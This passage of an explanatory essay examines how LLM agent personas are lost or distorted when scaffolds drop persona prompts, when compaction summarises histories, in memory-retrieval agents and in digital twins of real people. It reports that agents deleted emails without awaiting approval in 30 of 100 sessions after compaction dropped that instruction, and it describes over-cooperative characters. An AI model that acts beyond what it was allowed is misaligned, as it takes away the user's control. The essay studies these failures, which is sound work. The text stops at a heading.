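Fraile Navarro calls an identity "represented" if the model has information about it, and "enacted" if the model speaks and acts from it as "I". After the prompt disappeared, Paul's messages remained in the history, so the model could still describe Paul, but it no longer spoke and acted as Paul.

Fraile Navarro sent the 37 agents that had failed the user's objection from the original incident, where it had seemed to fix the problem, and only 13 returned to ordinary conversation as Paul. The most common response was to treat the objection as part of someone else's conversation. One agent replied, "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me."

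An agent could seem normal to a user and yet no longer be Paul. In one follow-up, the greeting left out Paul's name, and none of the ten agents without the persona prompt dissociated. But when asked directly who they were, all ten identified themselves as Claude. So the name in the original greeting had revealed the change but had not caused it.

This result also makes the persona-rich conversations harder to interpret. Fraile Navarro takes them as evidence that history can sustain an enacted persona, but added the question about identity only in a later follow-up. Some of those 20 agents might also have answered "Claude" if asked.

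In the clearest test of a silent change, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had dissociated and then apparently recovered after the user objected, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of these 18 agents answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 controls that had kept the prompt.

Those figures come from a secondary analysis. The planned coding was hard to apply to the controls, which typically said that they were Paul and that Opus 4.5 was the underlying model. It was unclear whether this counted as identifying as Paul. Under the planned rules, the designated judge counted 0 of 18 recovered agents and 15 of 17 controls as Paul, but the count for the controls ranged from 6 to 17 across three model coders. Under a stricter scheme, only replies that claimed to be Paul without naming the model counted, and neither group had any.

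Fraile Navarro then wrote a scheme that classified each reply by the identity it presented as "I". A reply could mention both Paul and Claude, but "I'm Paul, running on Opus" would count as Paul, and "I'm Claude, and Paul is the bot's name" would count as Claude. The three coders agreed on every reply under this scheme. Changing the rules after seeing the answers can bias a result, but the two groups also differed under the planned rules, whichever coder scored them. The difference is therefore probably real, even if the exact counts depend on the scheme.

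It is less clear how much the difference affects behaviour. The question measured only what the agents called themselves, and Fraile Navarro didn't test whether those that called themselves Claude also made different choices. The *ANIMASK* characters' interviews didn't predict their choices, and similarly, an agent that calls itself Claude might still work much as Paul would.

### What the model fell back to

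The agents without the prompt described themselves as Claude, an AI assistant. Fraile Navarro interprets this as the model returning to its trained default once there was no persona prompt to prevent it, and connects it to the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues.

But training may not have been the only reason the model shifted towards Claude. After Paul's description disappeared, the 27,478 characters left in the system prompt were Claude Code's own instructions, so the model still had privileged instructions for another role. Anthropic's manual for Claude Code describes its default identity as a coding assistant and advises developers who want a different identity to replace the whole prompt rather than add to it. A test with an empty system prompt would help separate the effect of these instructions from that of training.

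OpenClaw has since removed much of this competition. According to the current version of its *CLI backends*, OpenClaw agents now replace Claude Code's default prompt with their own, although Claude Code still adds a short line about its identity. If a scaffold lost the persona under this arrangement, the model might fall back differently.

These experiments all used the same model, persona and kind of scaffold. Fraile Navarro also sent the heartbeats in quick succession, so the results don't show what happens to an agent over days or months. The basic lesson about software probably applies to other agents, since no model can follow a description it doesn't receive. It is still unknown how quickly another model would revert or how long its history could sustain a persona.

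### Invisible changes during a long run

Suppose the materials scientist's run pauses overnight while a furnace cools, and the scaffold resumes it in the morning without her persona description. Her notes and earlier decisions are still in the history, so the model can continue the project and may copy her way of writing. The transcript would show no break, so a laboratory that read it might conclude that she had gradually become less cautious, when the default assistant had actually replaced her when the run resumed.

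She would also be unlikely to get much of the protection that conversation gave Paul, because tool output and scheduled messages contain little about who she is. Her own reasoning about the project might help if it is distinctive enough, but nobody has tested this.

Paul's scaffold would also have hidden some of the evidence. It removed heartbeat acknowledgements from the start and end of replies before delivering them, and dropped any reply this left empty. Of the 37 failed replies in the main experiment, 9 would never have reached the user, and another 19 would have arrived without the acknowledgement that showed something was wrong.

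Later changes to Claude Code fix the original problem, but a similar one could still appear later in a run. By default, Claude Code now records the system prompt on a conversation's first request and reuses it when the conversation resumes. According to Anthropic's manual, this lasts until compaction, when Claude Code switches to the prompt text supplied at the most recent launch, if any. A scaffold that sent the persona only once would therefore keep it when the conversation resumed, but lose it at the next compaction. In a long run, that might happen a thousand steps in, and the laboratory could easily blame the compaction summary for the loss.

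OpenClaw avoids this by turning the recording off and sending its current instructions on every turn, but other tools may not. The June 2026 version of OpenClaw's *CLI backends* no longer listed the first-turn-only setting among its defaults for Claude, but the setting still appeared in the sample configuration for custom tools. A developer who copied the sample could recreate the bug if their tool didn't store the prompt.

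A scaffold may also leave the persona out on purpose. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) describe a change in May that keeps persona and identity files out of sub-agents, the helpers an agent delegates work to. This makes sense for a helper that only has to search files. But if the materials scientist delegated an analysis, an assistant without her standards would decide which measurements to discard, and she would see only its conclusions.

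*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) proposes spreading an agent's identity over several separate stores, so that losing one doesn't erase the identity. That wouldn't have kept Paul active by itself, because the persona files survived but the scaffold didn't send them. Recording each request as it leaves the scaffold, as Fraile Navarro did, is a more direct safeguard. The laboratory could then check automatically that every request, including those to the scientist's sub-agents, contains her full description, and stop the run if it is missing. The laboratory would still need forked probes to test whether the model was acting on the description.

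## What is lost when an agent's history is summarised

Paul's scaffold kept the conversation history but lost the persona description. Compaction normally does the reverse, keeping the system prompt but replacing most of the history with a summary, sometimes dozens of times in one run. Any part of the materials scientist's character that exists only in the history, such as her reasons for distrusting an instrument, lasts only as long as each new summary includes it.

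### How compaction works

The procedure that Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, used to train a small model is typical. The scaffold monitors the length of the context as the agent works. When the context reaches a limit, in this case 32,000 tokens, the scaffold adds a message telling the model to write "a handoff summary for another agent". The message asks for:

- progress so far and the main decisions
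- important context, constraints or observations
- the remaining steps
- any data, examples or references the next agent will need

The scaffold then builds a new context from the original task prompt, the summary, and the agent's last step with its result. It keeps the prompt and the last step word for word and discards the rest of the old context, including any earlier summary. When the context fills up again, the model summarises a history that begins with its previous summary.

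Scaffolds often keep the full transcript on disk, but using it at every turn would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having Claude Fable 5 condense an 800,000-token history into 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Most agents therefore work from the latest summary, so each compaction can lose more of the history but cannot restore what earlier ones removed.

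The *RECAP* message contains no instruction to record voice, outlook or habits of judgment. The "constraints" might include a rule the laboratory had stated, but an unstated habit has no obvious place in the list. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses a very similar message, printed in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). That message covers the user's preferences but not the agent's.

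The model may also write the summary out of character. In *RECAP*, the working agent writes it with its usual instructions still in the context, but other scaffolds give the model a new role, such as "context summarization assistant". Something close to the default assistant then decides which parts of the scientist's history matter.

The new context may then present her past work as somebody else's. *RECAP* attributes the summary to "another agent" and Codex to "another language model", while the coding scaffold Pi states only that the earlier history was compacted. This wording could matter, because agents that lost Paul's prompt often treated his messages as a third party's. Nobody appears to have tested the wording's effect on a persona.

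### Less room for each detail

Summaries grow much more slowly than the histories they replace. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarise histories of about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. The histories grew 48-fold, but the average summary only tripled, from 981 to 3,015 tokens, so it fell from 48% of the history's length to 3%. If a project produces details at a steady rate, each detail has about a sixteenth as much room in the summary of the longest history as in that of the shortest.

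Cim and colleagues also report that asking for more detail made little difference. Their figures for gpt-oss-120B are more encouraging, though the summary was still short. Asking for a very detailed summary raised its length from 0.8% to 4.2% of a 96,000-token history.

The model has to choose what to include in the summary before anyone knows what the agent will need next. When the scientist is halfway through an analysis, the next step is an obvious thing to include, but her rule about second instruments may not have come up for 500 steps, so the summary could omit it.

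The choice of what to keep in a summary also varies by chance. Cim and colleagues summarised the same history ten times and compared the embeddings of the summaries. Depending on the model, the average similarity was 0.65 to 0.83 for 4,000-token histories but 0.47 to 0.62 for 96,000-token ones. Two copies of the scientist with identical histories could therefore diverge after a single compaction.

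A summary may get the facts right but leave out how the character interpreted them. *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a paper on memory for role-playing agents, criticises mainstream memory systems for storing isolated facts without that interpretation. For example, any scientist could have recorded "Cell 14 lost capacity at cycle 60", but a simulated scientist's decision to blame the test equipment rather than the cell reveals more about her judgment.

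### Where the persona is stored

A persona in the system prompt survives summarisation as long as the scaffold sends the prompt again. A persona in the first user message may be lost. *RECAP* keeps that message word for word, but the version of the OpenCode scaffold tested in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) keeps only what the summary repeats. If the persona comes from sample dialogues, working notes or the agent's own earlier behaviour, the summary replaces that material too, and the agent can recover it only if it saved the material in a file and rereads it.

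Compaction could even strengthen a persona if the scaffold resends its description. A 300-token description makes up 0.3% of a 100,000-token context, but about a quarter if an 860-token summary replaces everything else. Compaction also removes earlier lapses that the model might have copied. This possible benefit is untested for judgment, and Ding and colleagues found that compaction left drift in register almost unchanged.

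Resending the persona description can't restore project history that the summary drops, such as an instrument's false reading. Zhang and colleagues also showed, using story replays, that a persona carried only by the history is fragile even when that history isn't summarised.

### Constraints before and after compaction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether summaries preserve "side constraints", which are instructions about how to do a task that leave its goal unchanged. They wrote 15 constraints, three of each type:

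| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the model may do | Draft emails but never send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass on | Never include the user's name |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web first |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use only bullet points |

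The researchers added each constraint to the first user message of 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens, giving 750 instances per condition. They repeated this for histories of tool use, web research and ordinary chat. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint. To measure compliance, gpt-oss-120b then chose between a response that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it.

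The compaction methods kept only 17% of the constraints on average. The table below shows the results when gpt-oss-120b wrote the summaries using Pi's prompt, which has a section for constraints and preferences.

| History | Constraints kept | Compliance with no constraint given | Compliance with full history | Compliance after compaction | Compliance when constraint repeated after compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
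| Tool use | 36.3% | 46.1% | 65.1% | 60.7% | 98.4% |
| Web research | 19.6% | 49.1% | 70.7% | 56.2% | 96.1% |
| Chat | 0.0% | 51.2% | 59.2% | 51.2% | 95.1% |

Wang and colleagues summarise the effect on behaviour as effective retention:

ER = (*c*_compacted − *c*_none) / (*c*_repeated − *c*_none),

where each *c* is a compliance rate from the table. An ER of 1 means that compaction cost nothing, and 0 means that the constraint might as well never have been given. The results were 0.28 for tool use, 0.15 for web research and 0 for chat.

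Even without compaction, the model complied only 59–71% of the time when the constraint was at the start of the full history. It complied almost every time when the constraint came right after the summary. In the tool-use histories, compaction lowered compliance by only 4 points, because the model was already overlooking many constraints. The drop was 14.5 points in web research, the setting closest to an emulated researcher's work.

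Process constraints had the lowest average retention. The materials scientist's rule to "confirm every result on a second instrument" is a process constraint, so it may be especially likely to be lost in a summary. But the evidence is weak, because two of the three process constraints concerned the form of the reply, such as ending it with a one-line summary.

The same summariser also lost more of the constraints that appeared early in the tool-use histories. It kept 36% of those from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. People usually describe a persona at the start, where the losses were greatest.

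Better models may lose much less. In tests on histories of about 220,000 tokens, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in web research with Pi's prompt. It kept 26% with Anthropic's more general prompt, and 6.7% with Pi's prompt in ordinary chats. A laboratory would therefore need to test its own combination of model, prompt and task.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues told an agent to suggest emails to delete but wait for approval before deleting any. The agent deleted none before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. The 100 sessions used only 20 different summaries, so the exact rate is uncertain. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

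In their remedy, a small model reads each user message and keeps a separate list of constraints, which the scaffold adds after every summary. This preserved 90–95% of the constraints. It would protect a rule the laboratory had stated, but not a standard the scientist showed only through her decisions, because the small model extracts constraints only from what the user writes.

### Why the work can continue normally

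Salle and colleagues gave agents three kinds of long task: replicating machine-learning papers, rebuilding existing programs and training small language models. They varied how often compaction happened by setting the limit between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged about 15 compactions per run at the lowest limit and two at the highest, yet its scores barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores also barely changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored worse with more frequent compaction, getting 0.38 on paper replication at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more.

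Later summaries omitted more of the task rules. The program-rebuilding tasks had three rules, against copying the original, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

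An agent can continue its work after compaction because most of what it needs is on disk. It can reopen its code, read the results and see what remains to be done. A rule that appeared only in the conversation isn't in those files, and the benchmark score doesn't depend on whether the agent remembers the rule. Similarly, the materials scientist's data and scripts would survive every compaction, so she could finish a competent analysis on time even if the summary had dropped her reasons for doubting it.

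Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries omitted 6.2% of the user's requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what to change. Overall, the summaries kept 81% of 269 constraints, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The difference may be due to better models or to constraints that were more relevant to the work.

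The evidence that these omissions changed behaviour is weaker. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the compactions that omitted it and 0.3% of those that kept it, a difference that could easily be chance. In the coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 omitted constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%), which could also be chance.

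One reason may be that agents follow many rules by default. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real software projects. When a compression method kept only 0.8% of them, the model still chose the compliant option 80% of the time, perhaps partly because the earlier work contained traces of the constraints. If agents do follow many rules by default, the scientist's most distinctive habits are again most at risk.

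### Surviving ten compactions

Small losses add up over a long run. If a detail has probability *p* of surviving each compaction, its probability of surviving *n* of them is

P(*n*) = *p*^*n*.

If a detail has a probability *p* = 0.9 of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving ten is 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35. If 20 such details made up the scientist's way of working, about seven would remain. This calculation assumes that *p* stays the same and that surviving one compaction doesn't affect the chance of surviving the next.

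Real losses don't fit the assumption of a constant rate well. In the program-rebuilding runs, the first summary kept about 69% of the rules. At that rate, under 3% would remain after ten compactions, but the tenth summary still had 36%. Perhaps a rule is easy to copy into later summaries once it is in one summary's list of constraints. The average also combines models that keep most rules with models that keep almost none, which would make the loss look slower.

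Details can also disappear together. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent read ten facts from a file, which the experimenters then deleted. Every later summary contained either all ten facts or none, and the first contained none. In one run, a search accidentally brought the facts back, and they lasted for two more summaries. A scientist's habits might disappear together if they came from a single passage that the summary left out.

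A survival rate of 0.9 may also be too optimistic. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that 62% of general knowledge survived three rounds of compaction, but only 36% of corrections to procedure and 32% of facts about particular events did. These correspond to survival rates of about 0.85, 0.71 and 0.68 per round. If the rate for corrections stayed at 0.71, only about 3% would survive ten rounds.

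An agent can sometimes tell that a fact is missing. *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) compressed 2,000 pharmacology facts about 37-fold and tested a model on 20 of them. The model had lost 12, but it reported each one as missing and invented nothing. A lost habit is harder to notice because nobody asks about it. If the summary no longer mentions that the scientist checks readings on a second instrument, the scientist may accept the first reading without noticing that anything is missing.

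*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) found that agents that could look up discarded material recalled about 95% of twelve facts, while agents that relied on repeated summaries recalled about half. Retrieval could help the scientist in the same way if something prompts her to look.

### From constraints to character

These studies measured whether summaries preserved instructions and facts, not whether they preserved a person's character. Wang and colleagues count tone as an output constraint, but none of their 15 examples tests it. A sentence about metric units is also much easier to check for in a summary than a person's way of weighing evidence.

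The closest work on character is *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of a coding agent. It argues that a summary restates the agent's position "in another voice", which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. The materials scientist might write, "One run points to the electrolyte, but I don't believe it yet." A summary could turn this into "Likely cause: electrolyte", and the next could drop "likely", leaving the finding without her doubt.

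No published study appears to have measured whether a named person's judgment survives repeated compaction. Jiang and colleagues' training method suggests a way to do it. They reward the model for summaries that preserve its behaviour, which they measure by comparing its next-token probabilities with and without the full history. In simplified form, the distortion is

D = Σⱼ KL(π(· | *h̃*, *s*ⱼ) ‖ π(· | *h*, *s*ⱼ)),

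where *h* is the full history, *h̃* is the compacted context, *s*ⱼ is everything since compaction up to token *j*, and π gives the probabilities of the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Adding this measure to ordinary training raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on web research questions and from 46.8% to 51.1% on software tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested only task performance, so they don't show whether the method preserves a persona. An average over all tokens could also hide a change in judgment, since most of an agent's output is routine text such as commands and file names.

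A laboratory could instead measure the distortion only at decisions that test the scientist's judgment. But this measure uses the full-history agent as the correct baseline, so if the scientist had already drifted before compaction, a summary that preserved the drift would get a perfect score.

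## Simulations of real people built on interviews and memory

A scaffold can store every event in an agent's history and look up a few when the model needs them, instead of compacting the history. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built 25 fictional characters this way and ran them for two simulated days in Smallville, a video game town. The characters ran on a model that is now very old, but according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based agent memories still use the paper's scoring scheme.

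### Choosing what to remember

Each character began as a paragraph of description, which the software split into separate memories. Everything the character then saw or did joined the same list, called the memory stream. The stream soon grew too long to put in a prompt, so the software gave every memory a score before each decision:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance.

The software scored each memory by its recency, importance and relevance, each with a weight of 1. Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of simulated hours since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the software stores the memory. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and of the current situation. The software rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest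 becomes 1. It then adds the highest-scoring memories to the prompt, as many as fit.

Suppose the materials scientist had this kind of memory and was deciding whether to accept a low reading from cell 14. Three of her memories might score as follows, using invented numbers.

| Memory | Hours since retrieved | Importance | Similarity | Recency + importance + relevance, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
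| "The tester reported low capacity in cell 14" | 1 | 4 | 0.55 | 1 + 0.20 + 0.83 = 2.03 |
| "The sponsor threatened to end the project" | 48 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.76 + 1 + 0 = 1.76 |
| "I confirm every result on a second instrument" | 400 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.00 |

Her rule is the most relevant memory but ranks last. If only two memories fit in the prompt, the model decides without it. If the model had rated the rule's importance at 10, it would have ranked first with a score of 2.00, ahead of 1.83 for the reading and 1.42 for the sponsor.

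A low rating is likely, though, because the prompt asks for a rating of how "poignant" a memory is, with brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. A laboratory habit is closer to brushing teeth. Gao, Sheng and colleagues (*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, 2026) found more general problems with these ratings. People chose among three candidate ratings from GPT-4o for each memory. Their choice matched GPT-4o's own top choice 29.3% of the time, while random picking would match about 33% of the time. Only one person judged each memory, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed.

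The recency term also works against a persona supplied at the start. Recency is measured from the last time a memory was retrieved, so a rule that the scientist uses every day stays near the top, while one that hasn't come up for a while ranks lower. Because of the rescaling, the memory that has gone longest without being retrieved gets 0 for recency, even if the run is only a few hours old.

Still, the software deletes nothing, so a similar enough situation can bring back an old memory. Retrieval can also keep details that a summary would lose. When Park and colleagues asked Isabella, a café worker in Smallville, what she was passionate about, she gave a vague answer about collaboration and cleanliness if she was working from a summary of all her experiences. With retrieved memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party.

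### Reflection

The characters also drew general conclusions from their experiences, a process called reflection. It ran whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which was two or three times a simulated day. The model read the character's 100 latest memories and generated three questions that those memories could answer. The software retrieved memories relevant to each question, and the model drew conclusions from them. The software stored these conclusions in the memory stream with pointers to the supporting memories, and later reflections could build on them.

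Reflection could preserve a habit that nobody had written down. If the materials scientist had rechecked five odd readings, a reflection might record that she distrusts single measurements, a standard that compaction would tend to lose.

But reflection could also turn a lapse into a principle. Suppose she accepted three single readings because time was short. The resulting reflection might be that she accepts clear readings without a second check, and the software could retrieve it the next time she faced the same choice. A laboratory could at least follow the pointers to see which decisions the reflection came from.

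Something similar may have happened to Isabella. Other characters suggested holding a Shakespeare reading or a networking event at her party, and she rarely refused, although neither idea suited her. When later asked if she liked English literature, she replied, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" Park and colleagues suspect that training had made the model too cooperative. The memory system may have contributed, because it stored other characters' suggestions in her memory stream and would tend to retrieve them when she was asked about literature. The software also regularly rebuilt part of each character's self-description from retrieved memories, so a borrowed interest could become part of the persona.

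The evaluation of these characters couldn't detect this kind of drift. At the end of the two days, 100 people ranked answers from different versions of each character by how believable they were, and a new love of literature is believable. Isabella is also fictional, so her answers couldn't be checked against a real person's. The full system ranked highest, followed by the version without reflection, and the version without any memory ranked lowest.

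A model simulating a real person may also confuse them with somebody else. In one simulation, a character described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations". A simulation of an obscure scientist with a famous namesake could go wrong in the same way.

### Interviews with a thousand people

Researchers can measure a simulation's fidelity to a real person only if that person answers the same questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They have since redone the study with Claude Opus 5.5.

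Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, covering subjects such as their life story, work, health, money and politics. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took a Big Five personality test. They also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to give to a stranger. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

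The researchers then gave Claude different kinds of information about each person and asked it to predict that person's answers. They removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview and never showed Claude the answers it had to predict.

| Information given to the model | Survey answers matched | Correlation on Big Five | Average error in games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
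| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| *The participants themselves, two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Picking the most common answer to every survey question would have matched 59.3% of answers, so demographics and short self-descriptions gave the model almost no information about the individual's views. The interview improved the match by about nine points over demographics. A one-paragraph description of a laboratory's scientist might be similarly uninformative.

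Most of that improvement came from what people said rather than how they said it. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, the match fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Discarding a random 80% of the interview lowered it to 67.1%. The questions mostly concerned facts and attitudes, so neither result shows that the model would still reproduce a person's habits of judgment after similar cuts.

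### Why people's own consistency is the benchmark

Participants gave the same survey answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time. Some had changed their minds, while others had misread a question or never had a firm opinion. It would be unreasonable to expect a simulation to match them better than they matched themselves, so Park and colleagues also report

normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy / participant's own consistency.

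With the interview and other survey answers, the normalised score is 72.8 / 79.5 ≈ 0.92. The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was also a normalised score, and that the simulations did not match 85% of people's answers. In the current version, the normalised scores for interviews alone are 0.83 with the older GPT-4o and 0.88 with Claude Opus 5.5.

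A person's consistency is the right ceiling for a copy, but a predictor can exceed it. Suppose somebody answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, at random. Two of her answers will agree with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

If a person answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, two of her answers will match 68% of the time. A perfect copy would also agree with her 68% of the time. A simulation that always answered "yes" would agree with her 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy (its agreement with her divided by her agreement with herself) of about 1.18. A score above 1 would therefore suggest that the simulation is more consistent than the person it represents.

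The same correction matters for measuring drift. If the real materials scientist accepts a result from a single instrument one time in ten, an emulation that does so equally often hasn't drifted. A laboratory could find her rate by giving her the same set of decisions twice. The gap between the two tests should match the length of the run, because people change more over longer periods. Park and colleagues compared their participants with earlier General Social Survey respondents, who were questioned every two years. On 108 of 131 questions, the participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than the reliability estimated from the earlier surveys.

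A simulation also reflects the person at a particular time. When the researchers scored the simulations against participants' second set of answers, the best accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. This may be because the survey answers in the prompt came from the first session and reflected some of the participants' passing moods and mistakes in that session.

### Critical tests of digital twins

Simulations of particular real people are often called digital twins. *Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng et al., 2026) describes systematic ways these twins misrepresent people, and Park and colleagues reran some of its tests.

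One test checks whether a twin resembles its person more than it resembles a simulation given no information about anyone. Twins built from demographics failed, agreeing with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey answers passed, agreeing with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. This test would suit an emulated researcher well, because it could show her becoming a generic scientist even while most of her answers still looked reasonable.

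The richer twins' answers still varied less from person to person than real people's answers did. Their standard deviation was 87% of the real one, up from 70% for demographic twins. Twins of people with unusual views are therefore likely to be too ordinary, which is a problem if the laboratory chose its scientist for her unusual judgment. Across five psychology experiments, the typical effect on the twins was 4.9 times the effect on the human participants.

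The results from the economic games are the most worrying for an emulated researcher. No amount of background information helped, and no twin predicted people's choices better than the average choice in each game would have. The twins also leaned too far towards the choice that would earn the player the most money, even with richer information. One reason may be that the interviews contained little about such choices. Another run of Claude read 200 transcripts and found that none stated how the person would play. It found a basis for inferring this in only 5.5% of cases.

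If research decisions are similar, a two-hour interview could teach a model what the materials scientist believes about evidence, but not what she does when a deadline is close and the second instrument is booked. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of observed behaviour to the interviews. Her laboratory notebooks, for example, could show which results she repeated and which she accepted without repeating.

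### A fresh start for every few questions

The normalised score of 0.92 was measured on a simulation that had done no work beforehand. Each prompt contained the information about the person and at most four survey questions, and the next prompt started afresh, so the twin's earlier answers could not influence its later ones. The only exception was its earlier choices within an experiment where these mattered.

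Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing, and experts on his work could pick his real answer out of five only about half the time. Each answer was a short reply to a separate question, so this test also couldn't show whether the model would still reason like Dennett after a long investigation.

Combining two existing methods would help fill this gap. *Lyfe Agents* (2023), a study of characters in a simulated world, interviewed its agents before and after a simulation to see how they had changed. A laboratory could give an emulated researcher a set of questions and decisions at the start of a run and again later through forked probes, while the real researcher answered the same set twice. A fall in normalised accuracy larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same simulation would be a sign of drift.

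### Real people in simulated meetings

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, compared early and late behaviour in simulations of real people. They used recordings of public meetings of a US appeals court, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. Software identified who was speaking, and GPT-5 wrote a profile of each speaker from their 25 longest speeches. The researchers then fine-tuned three open-weight models on the transcripts and had them simulate whole meetings, with the participants speaking in turn.

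To measure fidelity, the researchers trained a classifier on the real transcripts to recognise who was speaking, then applied it to the simulated speech. Speaker attribution accuracy is the share of turns that the classifier assigned to the intended person. The researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between the first and last tenths of each meeting. They tested each model with and without tags labelling each turn's purpose, such as proposing a motion.

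| Model | Prompt only, no tags | Prompt only, with tags | Fine-tuned, no tags | Fine-tuned, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.10 | −0.12 | +0.10 | +0.08 |

With only a prompt, recognition accuracy for the speakers fell in five of the six settings, with an average change of −0.095. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose in three settings and fell in three, and the average change was close to zero. The average absolute change was 0.098 with only a prompt and 0.063 after fine-tuning. For Llama, however, accuracy fell slightly more with fine-tuning than without it.

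A second measure gave a clearer result. For each person, the researchers trained another classifier to judge whether that person could plausibly have spoken a given turn. In all six fine-tuned settings, more turns passed this test at the end of the meeting than at the start.

These results suggest that a simulated person need not fade as a run gets longer, and that where the persona is stored matters. When Merrill and Srivastava removed the profile from the prompt, the models without fine-tuning became much less recognisable and often fell back on generic summaries, while the fine-tuned models depended much less on the prompt. A fine-tuned emulation might therefore keep more of its persona if a scaffold dropped the description, as Paul's scaffold did.

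But the personas did not face several of the pressures of a long autonomous run. At each turn the model saw only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting (roughly 750 words), so the persona description never became a small part of a long context. The meetings were also fairly short. The simulated clock advanced by one minute per turn plus one minute per 100 words, so a three-hour meeting of 100-word turns would have had only 90 turns.

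The simulations may also have improved over time partly because the models had more discussion to work from. Merrill and Srivastava point out that they had trained the models to continue an existing discussion. A simulated meeting started with almost no discussion and came to look more like the training data as it went on. The surrounding text then supported the persona, as it did in the interviews with fictional characters. If the laboratory had trained its model of a materials scientist only on her published papers, tool output would give the persona no such support. Training the model on records of her at work, including instrument logs and the decisions she made after reading them, might provide support closer to what the simulated councillors had.

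Accuracy was also low throughout. Averaged over the six settings, the classifier recognised the intended speaker in about 16% of turns without fine-tuning and 28% with it. Even with fine-tuning, it matched most turns to a different speaker, so a simulation can be stable without being faithful to the person it represents.

Fine-tuning made the simulated speakers sound more like the right people, but it didn't make their behaviour more coherent. GPT-5 checked whether each speaker's vote agreed with what the speaker had argued earlier in the meeting. The average rate of agreement was 71% without fine-tuning and 68% with it. The test measured only self-consistency, so it doesn't show whether the real councillors would have voted the same way.

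## Whether the persona reaches the model's reasoning

A persona's words and decisions can differ within a single reply, as the simulated councillors' speeches and votes did. Suppose the simulated materials scientist sees an odd capacity reading and answers, "I don't believe a number I've only seen once." Just before that, the model's chain of thought reads, "The persona is a sceptical scientist, so I should sound doubtful. Then I'll start the electrolyte analysis." The answer is in her voice, but an assistant planned it and chose to start the electrolyte analysis, when she would have booked the second instrument.

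In a conversation, it might not matter much whether the persona reaches the model's reasoning, because the user came for the reply. But most steps of a research run have no reader. The model looks at a log, reasons about it and calls a tool, and the simulated scientist's voice may not appear at all. Her judgment has to show in the model's decisions, and a reasoning model works out much of what it will do in its chain of thought.

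### When reasoning hurts role-play

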